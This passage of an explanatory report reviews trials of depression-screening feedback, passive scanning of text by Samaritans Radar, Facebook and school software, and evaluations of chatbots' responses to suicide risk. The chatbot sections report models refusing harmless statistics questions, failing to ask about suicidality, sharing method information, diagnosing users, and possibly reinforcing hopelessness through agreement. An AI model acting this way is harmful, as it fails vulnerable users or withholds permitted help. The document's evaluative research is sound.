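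These findings count against the fear that online results send many healthy people to doctors who then medicate them. They are weaker evidence about people who seek out a depression test, because the DISCOVER participants had signed up for a study of stress. The researchers acknowledge that someone who deliberately takes a test may be more likely to act on the result. This may also apply to someone who asks a chatbot "Am I depressed?"

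### Did standard feedback worsen suicidal thoughts?

At one month, suicidal thoughts had worsened in 37 of 300 people who received standard feedback and 20 of 312 who received none. If the difference is real, standard feedback worsened suicidal thoughts in about 6 in every 100 people, though the plausible range is wide, from roughly 1 to more than 10.

There are good reasons to doubt this finding. The researchers planned the analysis of harms after the trial had begun, so they hadn't designed the trial to answer this question. But they registered their plan before analysing the data, and it included suicidal ideation from the start, so they didn't search the data for an alarming result and report only that.

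The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. The researchers compared each of the two kinds of feedback with no feedback on the eight outcomes in the table, making 16 comparisons. If feedback had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be about 56%. The outcomes overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower. A strict correction for 16 comparisons would require a p-value of about 0.003, and this result's p-value was 0.014. The researchers chose not to correct because they thought missing a real harm would be worse than raising a false alarm, which is reasonable for a safety analysis.

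The one-month gap between standard and tailored feedback (12.3% against 8.1%) could be due to chance, and it's hard to see why a page with general information would provoke suicidal thoughts when a personalised page with the same information didn't. Combining both feedback groups gives a rate of 10.2%, against 6.4% without feedback, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance. By six months the gap between standard feedback and none had nearly closed, and the tailored feedback group had the highest rate.

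The groups also differed slightly at the start, when 19% of the no-feedback group had such thoughts on more than half the days, compared with 13% of the standard group. People who start near the top of a scale have less room to get worse, and these were also the people who saw the extra page urging them to get help. The published relative risk of 1.92 doesn't adjust for this imbalance, which is too small to explain the whole gap but may have widened it.

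When the researchers made the worst-case assumption that everyone who dropped out had got worse, the relative risk fell to 1.26 and was no longer statistically significant. This is less damaging than it sounds, because about 200 people had no one-month data, and adding them as cases in every group pulls the ratio towards 1 even if the original effect was real. The finding held up in the other checks.

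Finally, the outcome is a single answer to item 9. A one-step rise doesn't mean that someone will attempt suicide, and the study didn't measure attempts.

This result looks like a warning that needs a proper test. A new trial would need about 380 people per group with complete data to detect a difference this large, or around 1,300 to detect one half as large. The larger sample is safer, because surprising first results often turn out to be exaggerated. Even a small, temporary effect could matter because so many people use these tests. Sikorski reports that about half a million people a year complete the one on a German depression charity's website, and about a million use the one run by Mental Health America, a US charity.

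### An Australian trial and a German one in doctors' surgeries

The earlier Australian trial that recruited through Facebook (Batterham and colleagues, 2016) also found no overall benefit. It randomised 2,773 adults who had answered questions about depression or social anxiety. The feedback group saw a traffic-light image showing low, medium or high risk, with links to suitable help, while the others received only general advice.

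Three months later, feedback about depression had made no significant difference to whether people used professional services. Among people tested for social anxiety, use of services rose less with feedback than without it. Perhaps some of those who got feedback used the online self-help programmes that the page recommended, but their symptoms didn't improve more than those of people who got none. The results are uncertain because most participants dropped out, especially those who had received feedback. Sikorski adds that the trial didn't exclude people who already had a diagnosis or treatment, who would have learned little from a positive result.

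Feedback might work better when the patient is about to see a doctor. *Clinical effectiveness of patient-targeted feedback following depression screening in general practice* (Löwe, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this in 64 German practices. The trial, GET.FEEDBACK.GP, screened 8,129 patients in waiting rooms and randomised 1,030 who scored 10 or more and had no existing diagnosis. In one group nobody received the result, in another only the GP did, and in the third both the GP and the patient did. Staff handed over the results in closed envelopes before the consultation, and the GP's letter included a warning that a screening result is not a diagnosis (*Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*).

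Six months later, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 4.15 points with no feedback, 4.19 when only the GP received the result, and 4.91 when both the GP and the patient did. The differences between the three groups were not significant. The team's final report to its funder, *Depressionsscreening in der Hausarztpraxis* (Löwe, Braunschneider and Kohlmann, 2024), also compares the third group with the other two combined. The third group's scores fell by 0.75 points more, a difference that just reached significance but would be hard for a patient to notice.

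The letters did affect what happened in the consultation:

| | No feedback | GP only | GP and patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GP raised the subject of depression** | 27% | 44% | 56% |
| **Patient received information about depression** | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| **Patient was offered psychotherapy** | 14% | 19% | 23% |

Twice as many GPs raised depression when both they and their patients had the result. But the groups hardly differed in how many patients were offered antidepressants or were treated by a psychiatrist or psychotherapist, so the extra conversations seem to have led to little extra treatment.

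Women, people with a history of depression and people without an addiction seemed to benefit more. The trial was too small to test these subgroups properly, and when researchers examine many subgroups, some will differ by chance.

GET.FEEDBACK.GP offers limited reassurance about suicidal thoughts. At six months, it reported one patient with suicidal thoughts in each of the first two groups and none in the third. These counts are far too low to include everyone who ticked "several days", since nearly half of the DISCOVER participants reported such thoughts at the start. They probably cover only the most severe answers, so they can't show whether milder thoughts became more common, which is what DISCOVER measured.

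### Labels, expectations and shock

Critics of online screening have proposed several ways in which a positive result could hurt someone, especially someone who isn't depressed.

The simplest harm is labelling. Someone who thought they were tired and overworked now thinks they are mentally ill. They may worry more, or pay closer attention to every bad night. If they share common prejudices about mental illness, they may think less of themselves or hide the result from their family. Expecting symptoms can also produce them, which doctors call a nocebo effect. Someone who expects to feel hopeless because a test says they are depressed may start to feel that way.

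A false positive can also cause harm when someone brings the result to a doctor, who may give it too much weight and prescribe antidepressants. A healthy person may then have side effects, and will have used an appointment that someone else needed.

There is direct evidence for the first step of labelling. In the GP trial, patients recalled how they had felt just after the questionnaire:

| | No feedback | GP only | GP and patient |
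|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried about depression** | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| **Believed they were depressed** | 32% | 42% | 46% |

Feedback seems to have changed how patients saw themselves, but they were recalling this a year later, and later events may have coloured their memories. Half of those who received no result were worried anyway, so the questions themselves seem to account for much of the worry. Worrying about depression also isn't necessarily bad for someone who has it.

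The later steps have less support. In DISCOVER, feedback did not significantly increase depression or how troubled people were by their symptoms, and people with false positive results didn't fare noticeably worse than the others. But the researchers first measured these outcomes a month after the result, so they could have missed distress that lasted only an evening or a week. They suggest measuring distress shortly after the result.

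Sikorski interviewed 26 DISCOVER participants, aged 22 to 61, about the experience. Many described initial shock, which often gave way to relief at having an explanation or learning that they weren't alone and hadn't imagined their symptoms. Some felt sad or blamed themselves for not taking their condition seriously earlier. Others rejected the idea that they were depressed, which may partly explain why false positives did so little measurable harm. A few said the screening questions brought back distressing memories and intense emotions that took a lot of effort to cope with.

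Sikorski also cites focus groups that Kruzan and colleagues (2022) held with young adults. Some participants felt shocked, discouraged or concerned by their results, while others felt that online screening helped them understand themselves.

Interviews like these can show what kinds of reaction occur, but they provide little evidence of how common each one is, because the 26 interviewees had volunteered and were looking back over six months. When the DISCOVER team asked 909 participants by telephone about any negative effects of taking part, only nine reported any, with one in the no-feedback group and four in each of the other two groups. This is probably an undercount, because people may not want to tell a stranger on the telephone that a study made them feel suicidal.

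Two further explanations concern suicidal thoughts. Getting a result with no one to discuss it with may make a person feel hopeless, and being told to find a doctor may feel like another impossible task. Sikorski cites Jacobson and colleagues' (2022) study of internet searches, in which people were more likely to make searches suggesting suicidal intent after using screening sites that referred them to in-person care. That study wasn't randomised, so the sites that made referrals may have had users who were more severely ill to begin with.

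All these people had at least agreed to answer questions about their mood. A message about depression could be much more of a shock to someone whose posts had been scanned without their knowledge.

### Would a chatbot do better?

The three trials gave feedback through fixed pages or letters. Even DISCOVER's tailored version used only text that the researchers had written in advance, and participants couldn't ask it questions. The results therefore don't settle what would happen if a chatbot gave the feedback.

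A chatbot could address some of the weaknesses that these trials exposed. It could ask how the person interprets the result, explain that many people with the same score are not depressed, and help write a message to a GP. If someone replied that they now felt hopeless, the chatbot could respond immediately, whereas the DISCOVER team learned of any change a month later. Since most participants already suspected they were depressed, help with the next step seems more promising than a better explanation of the score.

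A chatbot could also make things worse. A person can ask it about the same result every night, and a model that tends to agree with its users may reinforce a bleak outlook. Its wording also varies, so a developer can't check every version of the message beforehand as the Hamburg team could.

A trial using DISCOVER's design could test these possibilities by randomly assigning people who screen positive to a fixed page, a chatbot, or a short call from a trained person. Sikorski suggests adding human guidance by telephone or chat, because it improves engagement and outcomes in online treatment programmes. The trial should measure distress and suicidal thoughts within days of people receiving their results.

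### The Google questionnaire

The argument about online tests became public in 2017, when Google began offering the PHQ-9 to people in the United States who searched for information about depression. The *BMJ* asked two experts whether it should. Ken Duckworth of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, the American charity that had worked with Google, supported this because he thought the test could help people get treatment sooner. Simon Gilbody, a professor at the University of York who studies depression screening, opposed it, warning of false positives and unnecessary treatment.

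At the time, the Australian trial was the only published randomised trial of feedback after online depression screening. DISCOVER's results, which came seven years later, did not clearly support either side. Feedback did not clearly make people more likely to get treatment, the benefit supporters had hoped for, and it did not make people with false-positive results more likely to get treatment they didn't need. The trial did find a possible harm, worse suicidal thoughts, which had not been the main worry in the debate.

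### Should anyone screen for depression?

Health authorities still disagree about whether to screen for depression, even when a doctor does it. Löwe and colleagues compare several guidelines. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on prevention, recommended screening all adults in 2023. Germany's 2022 national guideline and a 2016 Canadian clinical guideline recommend it only for people at higher risk. The 2022 guideline from NICE in England doesn't recommend systematic screening at all. Official screening advisory bodies in Canada and the UK have also declined to recommend it for adults in general.

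The American recommendation on depression screening does not extend to suicide risk. The task force considered screening adults for suicide risk at the same time and concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against it.

Supporters of screening point out that much depression goes unnoticed. Löwe and colleagues say that GPs detect only about half of cases, and that fewer than half of the patients they diagnose get adequate treatment. Untreated depression is more likely to become chronic, effective treatments exist, and a nine-question form costs almost nothing. If a patient complains only of back pain and poor sleep, the form may prompt the doctor to ask about mood.

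Opponents accept most of this but doubt that screening fixes it. Sending GPs their patients' scores hasn't been shown to make those patients better. False positives take up appointments, and the cases that doctors overlook may be milder on average and more likely to clear up without treatment. Many people also turn down treatment. Löwe and colleagues describe a trial in which only 37% of primary care patients who had screened positive accepted an offer of immediate treatment. At that rate, about 315 of the 850 depressed people the chatbot flagged in the earlier example would start treatment.

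Advocates and sceptics of screening have access to much the same trials but differ largely over what counts as evidence for it. In many of the successful programmes, patients who screened positive also got extra support, such as follow-up from a nurse or easier access to therapy. If these patients do better than patients who had neither screening nor support, an advocate can say that screening works when it is part of a good service. A sceptic can reply that the support caused the improvement, and that it might have helped patients who were already diagnosed just as much. A trial could separate the effect of screening from that of support by offering the same support to both groups and screening only one of them.

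DISCOVER and GET.FEEDBACK.GP can't show whether answering screening questions itself helps or harms people, because everyone in both trials was screened. They compare people who learned their result with people who didn't. If answering the questions makes people think about their mood and seek help, as some of Sikorski's interviewees said, all the groups would have benefited, and comparing them would not show that benefit. It also would not show any distress the questions caused.

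Researchers agree more about what has to follow a positive result. According to Sikorski, two recent evidence reviews, one American and one Canadian, suggest that any benefit from screening depends on the diagnosis and treatment that follow. The psychiatrist Peter Roy-Byrne, commenting on the GP trial, says screening can help only if patients with positive results get effective treatment, which depends on the GP's skills and time and on access to specialists. An app that only gives someone a score and a list of links doesn't provide diagnosis, treatment or access to specialists, so the case for screening in a doctor's surgery does little to support using the app.

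## What changes when text is scanned without the person asking?

Someone who fills in the PHQ-9 knows what the questions are for. They can stop halfway, or tell a doctor that they slept badly because of a new baby. Passive screening, which uses text written for another purpose, gives the writer no chance to correct a mistake. A student who writes a short story about a suicide may not know that software has flagged it until a head teacher or a police officer tells them.

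Missed cases also have different effects. A miss can falsely reassure a parent or school that expects alerts, but not a writer who doesn't know about the scan. People who know about the scan can avoid it by not writing things down.

Three well-documented deployments show how much depends on who receives the flag:

| | Text scanned | What it looks for | Who learns of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Samaritans Radar** | Public tweets | Signs of distress | A follower who signed up for alerts |
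| **Facebook's system** | Posts, comments and live videos | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Company reviewers, sometimes emergency services |
| **School software such as Gaggle** | Students' messages, documents and searches | Self-harm, bullying, abuse and violence | School staff, sometimes police |

None of them tries to establish whether someone has depression. Radar came closest, because "depressed" was one of the words it searched for. *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, describes a project that does target low mood. The researchers found that language models could use teenagers' smartphone data to predict when a depressed mood would emerge within days. They are developing an app that would nudge the teenagers themselves towards more positive thoughts.

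### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched an app called Radar at the end of October 2014. Anyone on Twitter could sign up, and the app checked the tweets of the people they followed for phrases such as "hate myself", "tired of being alone" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Samaritans argued that some people go online hoping someone will reach out, and that Radar gave their friends a second chance to see a tweet they had missed.

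The app protected its subscribers' privacy better than that of the people it was meant to help. It emailed alerts only to the subscriber and didn't tell the person who wrote the tweet. People who didn't want Radar to scan their tweets had to send the charity a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, so they had to know about the app first. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* quotes a petition warning that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to step up abuse when their targets were especially low. Other users mocked the app's false positives.

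Radar read only public tweets, and some defenders compared it to an ordinary keyword search. A data protection blog post, *So farewell then #samaritansradar…* (2014), replies that people objected to the whole process, in which the app monitored tweets, picked out the worrying ones and sent them to a third party without the writers' knowledge. This seems right, because an email alert draws attention to a sad tweet that would be easy to overlook among hundreds of others, and labels it as a sign of distress.

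The evidence behind the app was also weak. The launch announcement cited a 2013 study that found an association between rates of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. Such an association can exist even if most people who tweet "hate myself" are in no danger.

Samaritans suspended Radar less than two weeks after launching it and apologised to anyone it had distressed. The charity later closed the app permanently and deleted its data. Its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, told Civil Society that Radar "was not the right online tool". Radar ran too briefly to show whether such alerts help people.

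### Facebook and the European exception

Facebook tested its system on text posts in the United States before starting to extend it to other countries and to live video in November 2017. Rosen (2017) explains in the company's announcement, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, that the software uses the comments under a post as well as the post itself. Replies such as "Are you ok?" and "Can I help?" are strong signals. This approach draws on friends' knowledge of a person, but it probably works less well for isolated people whose posts nobody answers.

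A trained employee reviews what the software finds. Facebook (2018) says this reviewer can show the person helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend, and that the company may contact local authorities if the danger seems imminent. The software led first responders to make over 100 "wellness checks", or visits to see whether someone was safe, in the month before the announcement, and over 1,000 in total by September 2018. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US*. The 3,500 may also include people whom other users reported.

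None of these counts measures how many of the people were in danger or what happened after the visit. The Petrie-Flom Center (2018), a health law centre at Harvard, pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often the checks ended in involuntary hospitalisation. A hospital stay can prevent a suicide in the short term, but people are at high risk soon after they leave, so forcing someone into hospital could increase the danger.

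Facebook excluded the European Union from the start, citing "sensitivities" that it declined to discuss (Fortune, 2017). Becker's Hospital Review attributes the decision to the consent rules in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Those rules took effect in May 2018, six months after the launch, so they explain the original decision only if Facebook was planning ahead.

The exclusion was later partly relaxed. Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, announced that the software could now look for rule-breaking posts about suicide and self-harm in the EU. It could stop recommending them to other users and delete them when it was very confident, but it could not send them to human reviewers. After talks with the British health department and data protection regulator, Facebook's owner added human review in the UK in April 2022, but not in the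 EU.

As a result, software in the EU could hide or delete a distressed person's post, but no reviewer could follow up by offering the person help. The restriction also protects people from unwanted police visits. In the US, where reviewers could offer help and police visits were possible, the software found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020.

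### School software

Monitoring is now routine in American schools. *Hand in Hand*, a Center for Democracy & Technology report on surveys from the summer of 2025, found that 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitors students' online activity, but only 50% of parents said so. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% said it continues outside school hours and 29% said it covers students' own devices.

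In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell software for monitoring students online. Twelve said they monitor students around the clock, and ten said they use AI to flag content. Only six mentioned a team of people who check the flags. At two companies, staff may contact the police at their own discretion.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reports that Gaggle, a monitoring company, alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One former student said the software flagged her when she edited a friend's college essay, because the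 essay contained the words "mental health".

Gaggle says its human reviewers pass on less than 3% of what its AI flags, so the false alarms in Lawrence had presumably got past a human check. Even so, slightly more than a third of the alerts were about something real, close to the 39% of positive PHQ-9 results that are right when 10% of people are depressed. The comparison is loose, because the alerts also covered threats and nudity and nobody interviewed the students. But it suggests that the error rate is only part of the problem. A false alarm at school can bring in the principal or the police, while a false positive on a questionnaire may lead to an unnecessary doctor's appointment.

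In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these students may have been in serious danger. Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging.

The software must also have missed many students, or at least never brought them to the safety programme's attention. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* (Adrian, Coifman and colleagues, 2020) cites data suggesting that 17% of US high school students seriously consider suicide each year. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, perhaps 30,000 of them in high school, so about 5,000 might seriously consider suicide each year. The programme received about 125 alerts a year. Counsellors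 may have handled other cases without involving it, but the gap is very large.

Schools also use the software to punish students. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had helped identify students for discipline, and 54% said it had connected students with a counsellor, therapist or social worker, according to Education Week (2022). The center also reported that 44% said in 2022 that it had led to police contact with students. These are shares of teachers who knew of at least one case, so they don't show how many students were affected. According to the 2025 report, discipline and police contact remain common but haven't increased since the 2023–24 school year.

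Some students get into trouble for how they react when an adult confronts them about flagged text. The parent of a ninth grader said in an interview described by LAist that the police were contacted before she was. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle picked up a joke she made about killing people. Her mother said the joke was wrong and stupid but not a threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated it as "a teachable moment".

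The Lawrence school district let its contract with Gaggle end in 2025 but switched to similar software. Nine current and former students are suing the district, alleging that the monitoring amounts to illegal searches. The case was ongoing in July 2026, when a federal judge ordered the district to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs for breaking the state's open records law when it handled the students' requests, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026).

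### Do people write differently when they know?

Young adults support school monitoring of social media less than parents and teachers do. For *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity*, Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024) asked 529 Americans to rate their support for schools monitoring students' social media from 1 to 7. Adults aged 18 to 22 averaged 3.8, while parents and teachers averaged 4.9. Some young adults strongly favoured monitoring, usually for safety. Those against it worried about privacy, misuse of the data and losing trust in their school. Respondents who weren't heterosexual were also less supportive. They have a particular reason for concern, since 29% of LGBTQ+ students in the 2022 survey said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew.

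Burke and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey in which six in ten students said they weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online if they knew they were being monitored. In 2022, about half said so. These surveys measured comfort and didn't compare what students wrote before and after they learned of the monitoring. An experiment could test whether monitoring changes what people write by telling some volunteers that software would scan their diary entries for signs of distress and comparing their entries with those of volunteers who weren't told. Research on school security cameras hints at what it might find, since students thought that cameras often moved risky behaviour to places without them.

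A false alarm could teach someone to keep quiet. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against surveillance, describes a 13-year-old who wrote in a school assignment about a past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. The monitoring service Gaggle reported the assignment, and school officials reacted as if he were in crisis. He later said he had been "trying to be vulnerable with this teacher".

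When monitoring leads students to stop writing about suicidal thoughts, the software misses more students at risk, but its detection rate among those who still write about them doesn't fall. Suppose that 1,000 students in a district have suicidal thoughts, 400 of them write about it on school accounts, and the software detects 80% of those, or 320. If a quarter of the 400 stop writing about it once they know of the monitoring, the software detects 240. That is still 80% of the students who write about it, but sensitivity across all 1,000 has fallen from 32% to 24%. The 100 students who stopped may also have stopped confiding in a friend or teacher who would have helped. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

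### The case for scanning anyway

Any method that waits for people to ask for help will miss those who never ask. *Automated Monitoring of Suicidal Adolescents' Digital Media Use* (Biernesser, Zelazny and colleagues, 2021) notes that people disclose suicidal thoughts online more often than in person. Adrian and colleagues add that suicidal thoughts come and go, so continuous monitoring may catch what a yearly questionnaire would miss. Monitoring also takes up no lesson time. If it reduces disclosure only a little, a system that detects even a quarter of at-risk students could find many whom nobody had noticed.

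There is some evidence that scanning has helped individuals. Officials in Lawrence said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. K-12 Dive reported that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had heard from school staff and health care providers about cases in which such tools had worked. Very likely, at least some of these alerts reached a student in time.

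The companies claim far more than this. Gaggle says in its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) that it helped save 1,088 lives in one school year. When Education Week (2021) asked about an earlier total, the company said it based the figure on reports from school districts, on flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or on both. A suicide plan is an emergency, but many people who make one don't die by suicide, so counting plans will overstate the number of deaths prevented.

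GoGuardian, a competitor, says counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Those counties may differ from others in income or in access to mental health care. The company also credits its software for a drop in student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, from an average of two a year to none in four years. If two a year had been the district's long-run rate, the chance of four years without a death would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the average may reflect an unusually bad period, which is when a district is most likely to buy such software and to start other prevention work.

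Newsday reports that no independent study has shown that monitoring lowers student suicide rates. Members of the RAND team wrote in Time that researchers hadn't measured how many at-risk students the programs miss, or documented what happens to the students they flag. A trial could introduce the software in randomly chosen schools first, then compare hospital-treated self-harm, counselling and police contact in those schools and in schools still waiting for it. Suicides are too rare for a trial of realistic size to detect a difference.

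### Consent, notice and a way to object

Consent to passive screening should be separate from consent to use the service. People who accept a social network's terms don't think they are agreeing to a mental health assessment, and a student who has to use a school laptop can't freely refuse. O'Daffer and Bloss note that students who have only a school device are monitored more heavily than those who also have their own.

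Researchers don't always ask either. Utsa used 286,994 public Reddit posts to develop the anxiety classifier, and classed the work as not involving human subjects because the posts were public and anonymised. Utsa also suggests "unobtrusive screening" based on a person's first three posts. Using posts this way may satisfy research rules, but people post in an anxiety forum to find other anxious people, and few would expect to be screened.

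Screening programs can ask people before scanning their text. In a study by Adrian and colleagues, 111 students at a private high school chose to donate their social media data to a project developing a suicide-risk dashboard for school staff. Students and staff found the idea moderately acceptable and saw advantages over current practice, but raised concerns about privacy. The students were paid volunteers, so others may be less willing. An opt-in system will also miss some people who would benefit but don't sign up.

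Alongside, a chatbot for schools, immediately tells students when its software detects possible risk in their messages and lets them dispute the judgement. The chatbot says it is concerned about serious harm and asks, "did I get that right?" If the student answers no, a member of the company's clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours, according to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*. If the student confirms a severe issue, the chatbot asks about its severity, gives a crisis line number and helps write a safety plan, while the system automatically messages school staff. However, a student who has learned that answering yes alerts the school may answer no next time, even if the risk is real, and could then wait up to 24 hours for the clinical team's review.

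People also have to be told before their text is scanned. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises schools to tell families what the software tracks, why, and who sees the results, and to consider letting them opt out. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) says schools need enough mental health staff and a plan for responding to alerts before they buy the software. The Lawrence school district bought it before these were in place. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that the superintendent apologised to staff soon after the launch because they were overwhelmed by alerts and hadn't had enough training.

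The most important safeguard may be to limit how flags can be used. If a school can use a self-harm alert to discipline a student, or an employer or insurer can buy a prediction of depression, people have good reason to hide their distress. Banning these uses would protect people who are wrongly flagged and might also reduce missed cases, because people would risk less by being honest. The Petrie-Flom Center article proposes that US states either prohibit sharing suicide predictions or allow it only for narrow purposes such as research. It warns that legislators would have to draft such laws carefully, because an earlier court ruling could threaten limits on selling this kind of data.

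## Do chatbots notice suicide risk during a conversation?

Any chatbot that screens for depression will have users who are thinking about suicide, because suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of the mental health chatbot Sona, 13% of one group of users screened positive for suicide risk, as did 20.5% of a second group who had clinical symptoms.

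Suicide comes up only once on a paper PHQ-9, at item 9, but it can come up at any point in a conversation. Someone may answer "not at all" to item 9 and remark ten minutes later that their family would cope better without them. A chatbot that has already added up the score and moved on to sleep tips would miss that remark.

The leading chatbots now recognise most open statements of suicidal thoughts and seldom give dangerous replies to them. They do worse when a person only hints, when the signs build up over a long conversation, and when the chatbot needs to ask a direct question. The tests covered current suicidal thoughts and did not measure later suicide.

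### What a good response involves

The chatbot first has to detect that something may be wrong, and then ask about it. Otherwise it has to guess whether "I can't do this anymore" refers to a job or to being alive. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), which trains ordinary people to ask someone whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it.

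The chatbot's reply also has to be warm without agreeing that things are hopeless. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a skilled clinician accepts a patient's pain and still gently questions their belief that they are a burden. If the person needs more help, the chatbot has to name a service they can reach now. It has to keep doing all of this throughout a long conversation, even if the person changes the subject or says they are only asking for a story.

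A chatbot must detect suicide risk, ask about it, respond, refer the user to help and stay consistent. If it gets each of these five steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it gets all five right in only about 59% of conversations. Most tests cover only some of the steps, so a good score on one test can be misleading.

### The study of 29 chatbots

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) reported the worst results, which Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* summarises. They used the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to test 29 chatbots, and none met the standard for an adequate response. According to Scienceline, 24 were mental health apps and five were general-purpose models. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that 52% of the chatbots were marginal and 48% inadequate, which works out at 15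 and 14 chatbots.

Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reports that most of the 29 chatbots offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong, so not all of them failed to notice the risk. A number that doesn't work in their country hardly helps a person in crisis, but a developer can fix that with an up-to-date list, which is much easier than fixing a failure to recognise risk.

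Science in Poland reports that chatbots also often failed to say clearly that they are not crisis services. The researchers want minimum standards for mental health chatbots, including automatic detection of suicide risk, immediate escalation and correct local emergency numbers.

Many other studies have found similar problems. Shankar, Lim and Xu (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, reviewed 27 studies published between 2023 and 2025, and 21 of them (78%) reported inadequate crisis detection. That percentage is the share of studies that raised the problem, not the rate at which chatbots miss a crisis, and the studies range from interviews with five people to large trials. Shankar and colleagues also cite Campbell and colleagues, who found that chatbots' responses about suicide had improved over time but still had serious gaps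 at higher levels of risk.

### Thirty questions, asked a hundred times each

A chatbot can give a different answer each time someone asks the same question, so one good reply proves little. McBain and colleagues (2025), at RAND, therefore asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers. Clinicians had rated the risk of each question on a five-point scale, from requests for national statistics (lowest) to requests for help with a suicide attempt (highest). The researchers counted how often each chatbot answered directly.

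According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the chatbots' responses largely matched the clinicians' ratings at both ends of the scale but were inconsistent in between. ChatGPT and Claude tended to answer some questions about how deadly different methods are directly. Gemini often refused to answer even harmless questions, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. PsyPost adds that some replies gave an outdated hotline number.

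The companies have since replaced the versions that McBain and colleagues tested. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same 30 questions to three newer OpenAI models and to the mental health chatbot Ash, again 100 times each. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was direct:

| Clinicians' risk rating | Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
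|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very low** | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| **Low** | 5 | 89% | 93% | 92% | 27% |
| **Medium** | 10 | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| **High** | 5 | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| **Very high** | 6 | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5's rate of direct answers follows the clinicians' ratings most closely, falling steadily from 100% to zero. GPT-5.1 is newer but follows the ratings less closely, and it answered high-risk questions directly more often than medium-risk ones. Its 14% in the bottom row comes from one question that it answered directly 81% of the time.

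Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash adjusts its answers to risk better than the OpenAI models do. The table supports this only for high-risk questions. Ash hardly ever answered those directly, but it also avoided 95% of the very-low-risk questions, and it answered those less often than medium-risk ones. This may be reasonable in an app where people come to talk about their feelings, since a question about suicide statistics there could well be personal, but it would be a nuisance in a chatbot that students use for homework.

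A direct answer is sometimes appropriate. Two of the medium-risk questions ask what advice the chatbot has for someone with suicidal thoughts, and a person in that position needs an answer. The test also uses single questions outside any conversation, so it measures how cautious a chatbot is about a topic but can't show whether it would have noticed that the person asking was in danger.

### Detecting risk without asking about it

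VERA-MH, a test created by the mental health care company Spring Health, comes closer to a real conversation. One language model plays a person with a given age, history and level of suicide risk and talks to the chatbot being tested. A second model then judges the transcript by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, held a supportive conversation and respected the limits of what an AI system should do. The second model rates each of these five areas as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant.

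Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an early version against human judgement. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each up to 20 turns long. Six licensed clinicians applied the same criteria as the judge, with three of them rating each conversation, which gave 270 ratings in each area. These were some of the faults that clinicians classed as having high potential for harm:

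| Fault | Share of the 270 ratings |
|---|---|
| **Failed to flag signs of risk** | 1.5% |
| **Failed to ask whether the person was suicidal or unsafe** | 53% |
| **Gave no specific, valid 24-hour crisis service** | 15% |
| **Diagnosed the person with a mental health condition** | 10% |
| **Shared information about suicide methods** | 4% |

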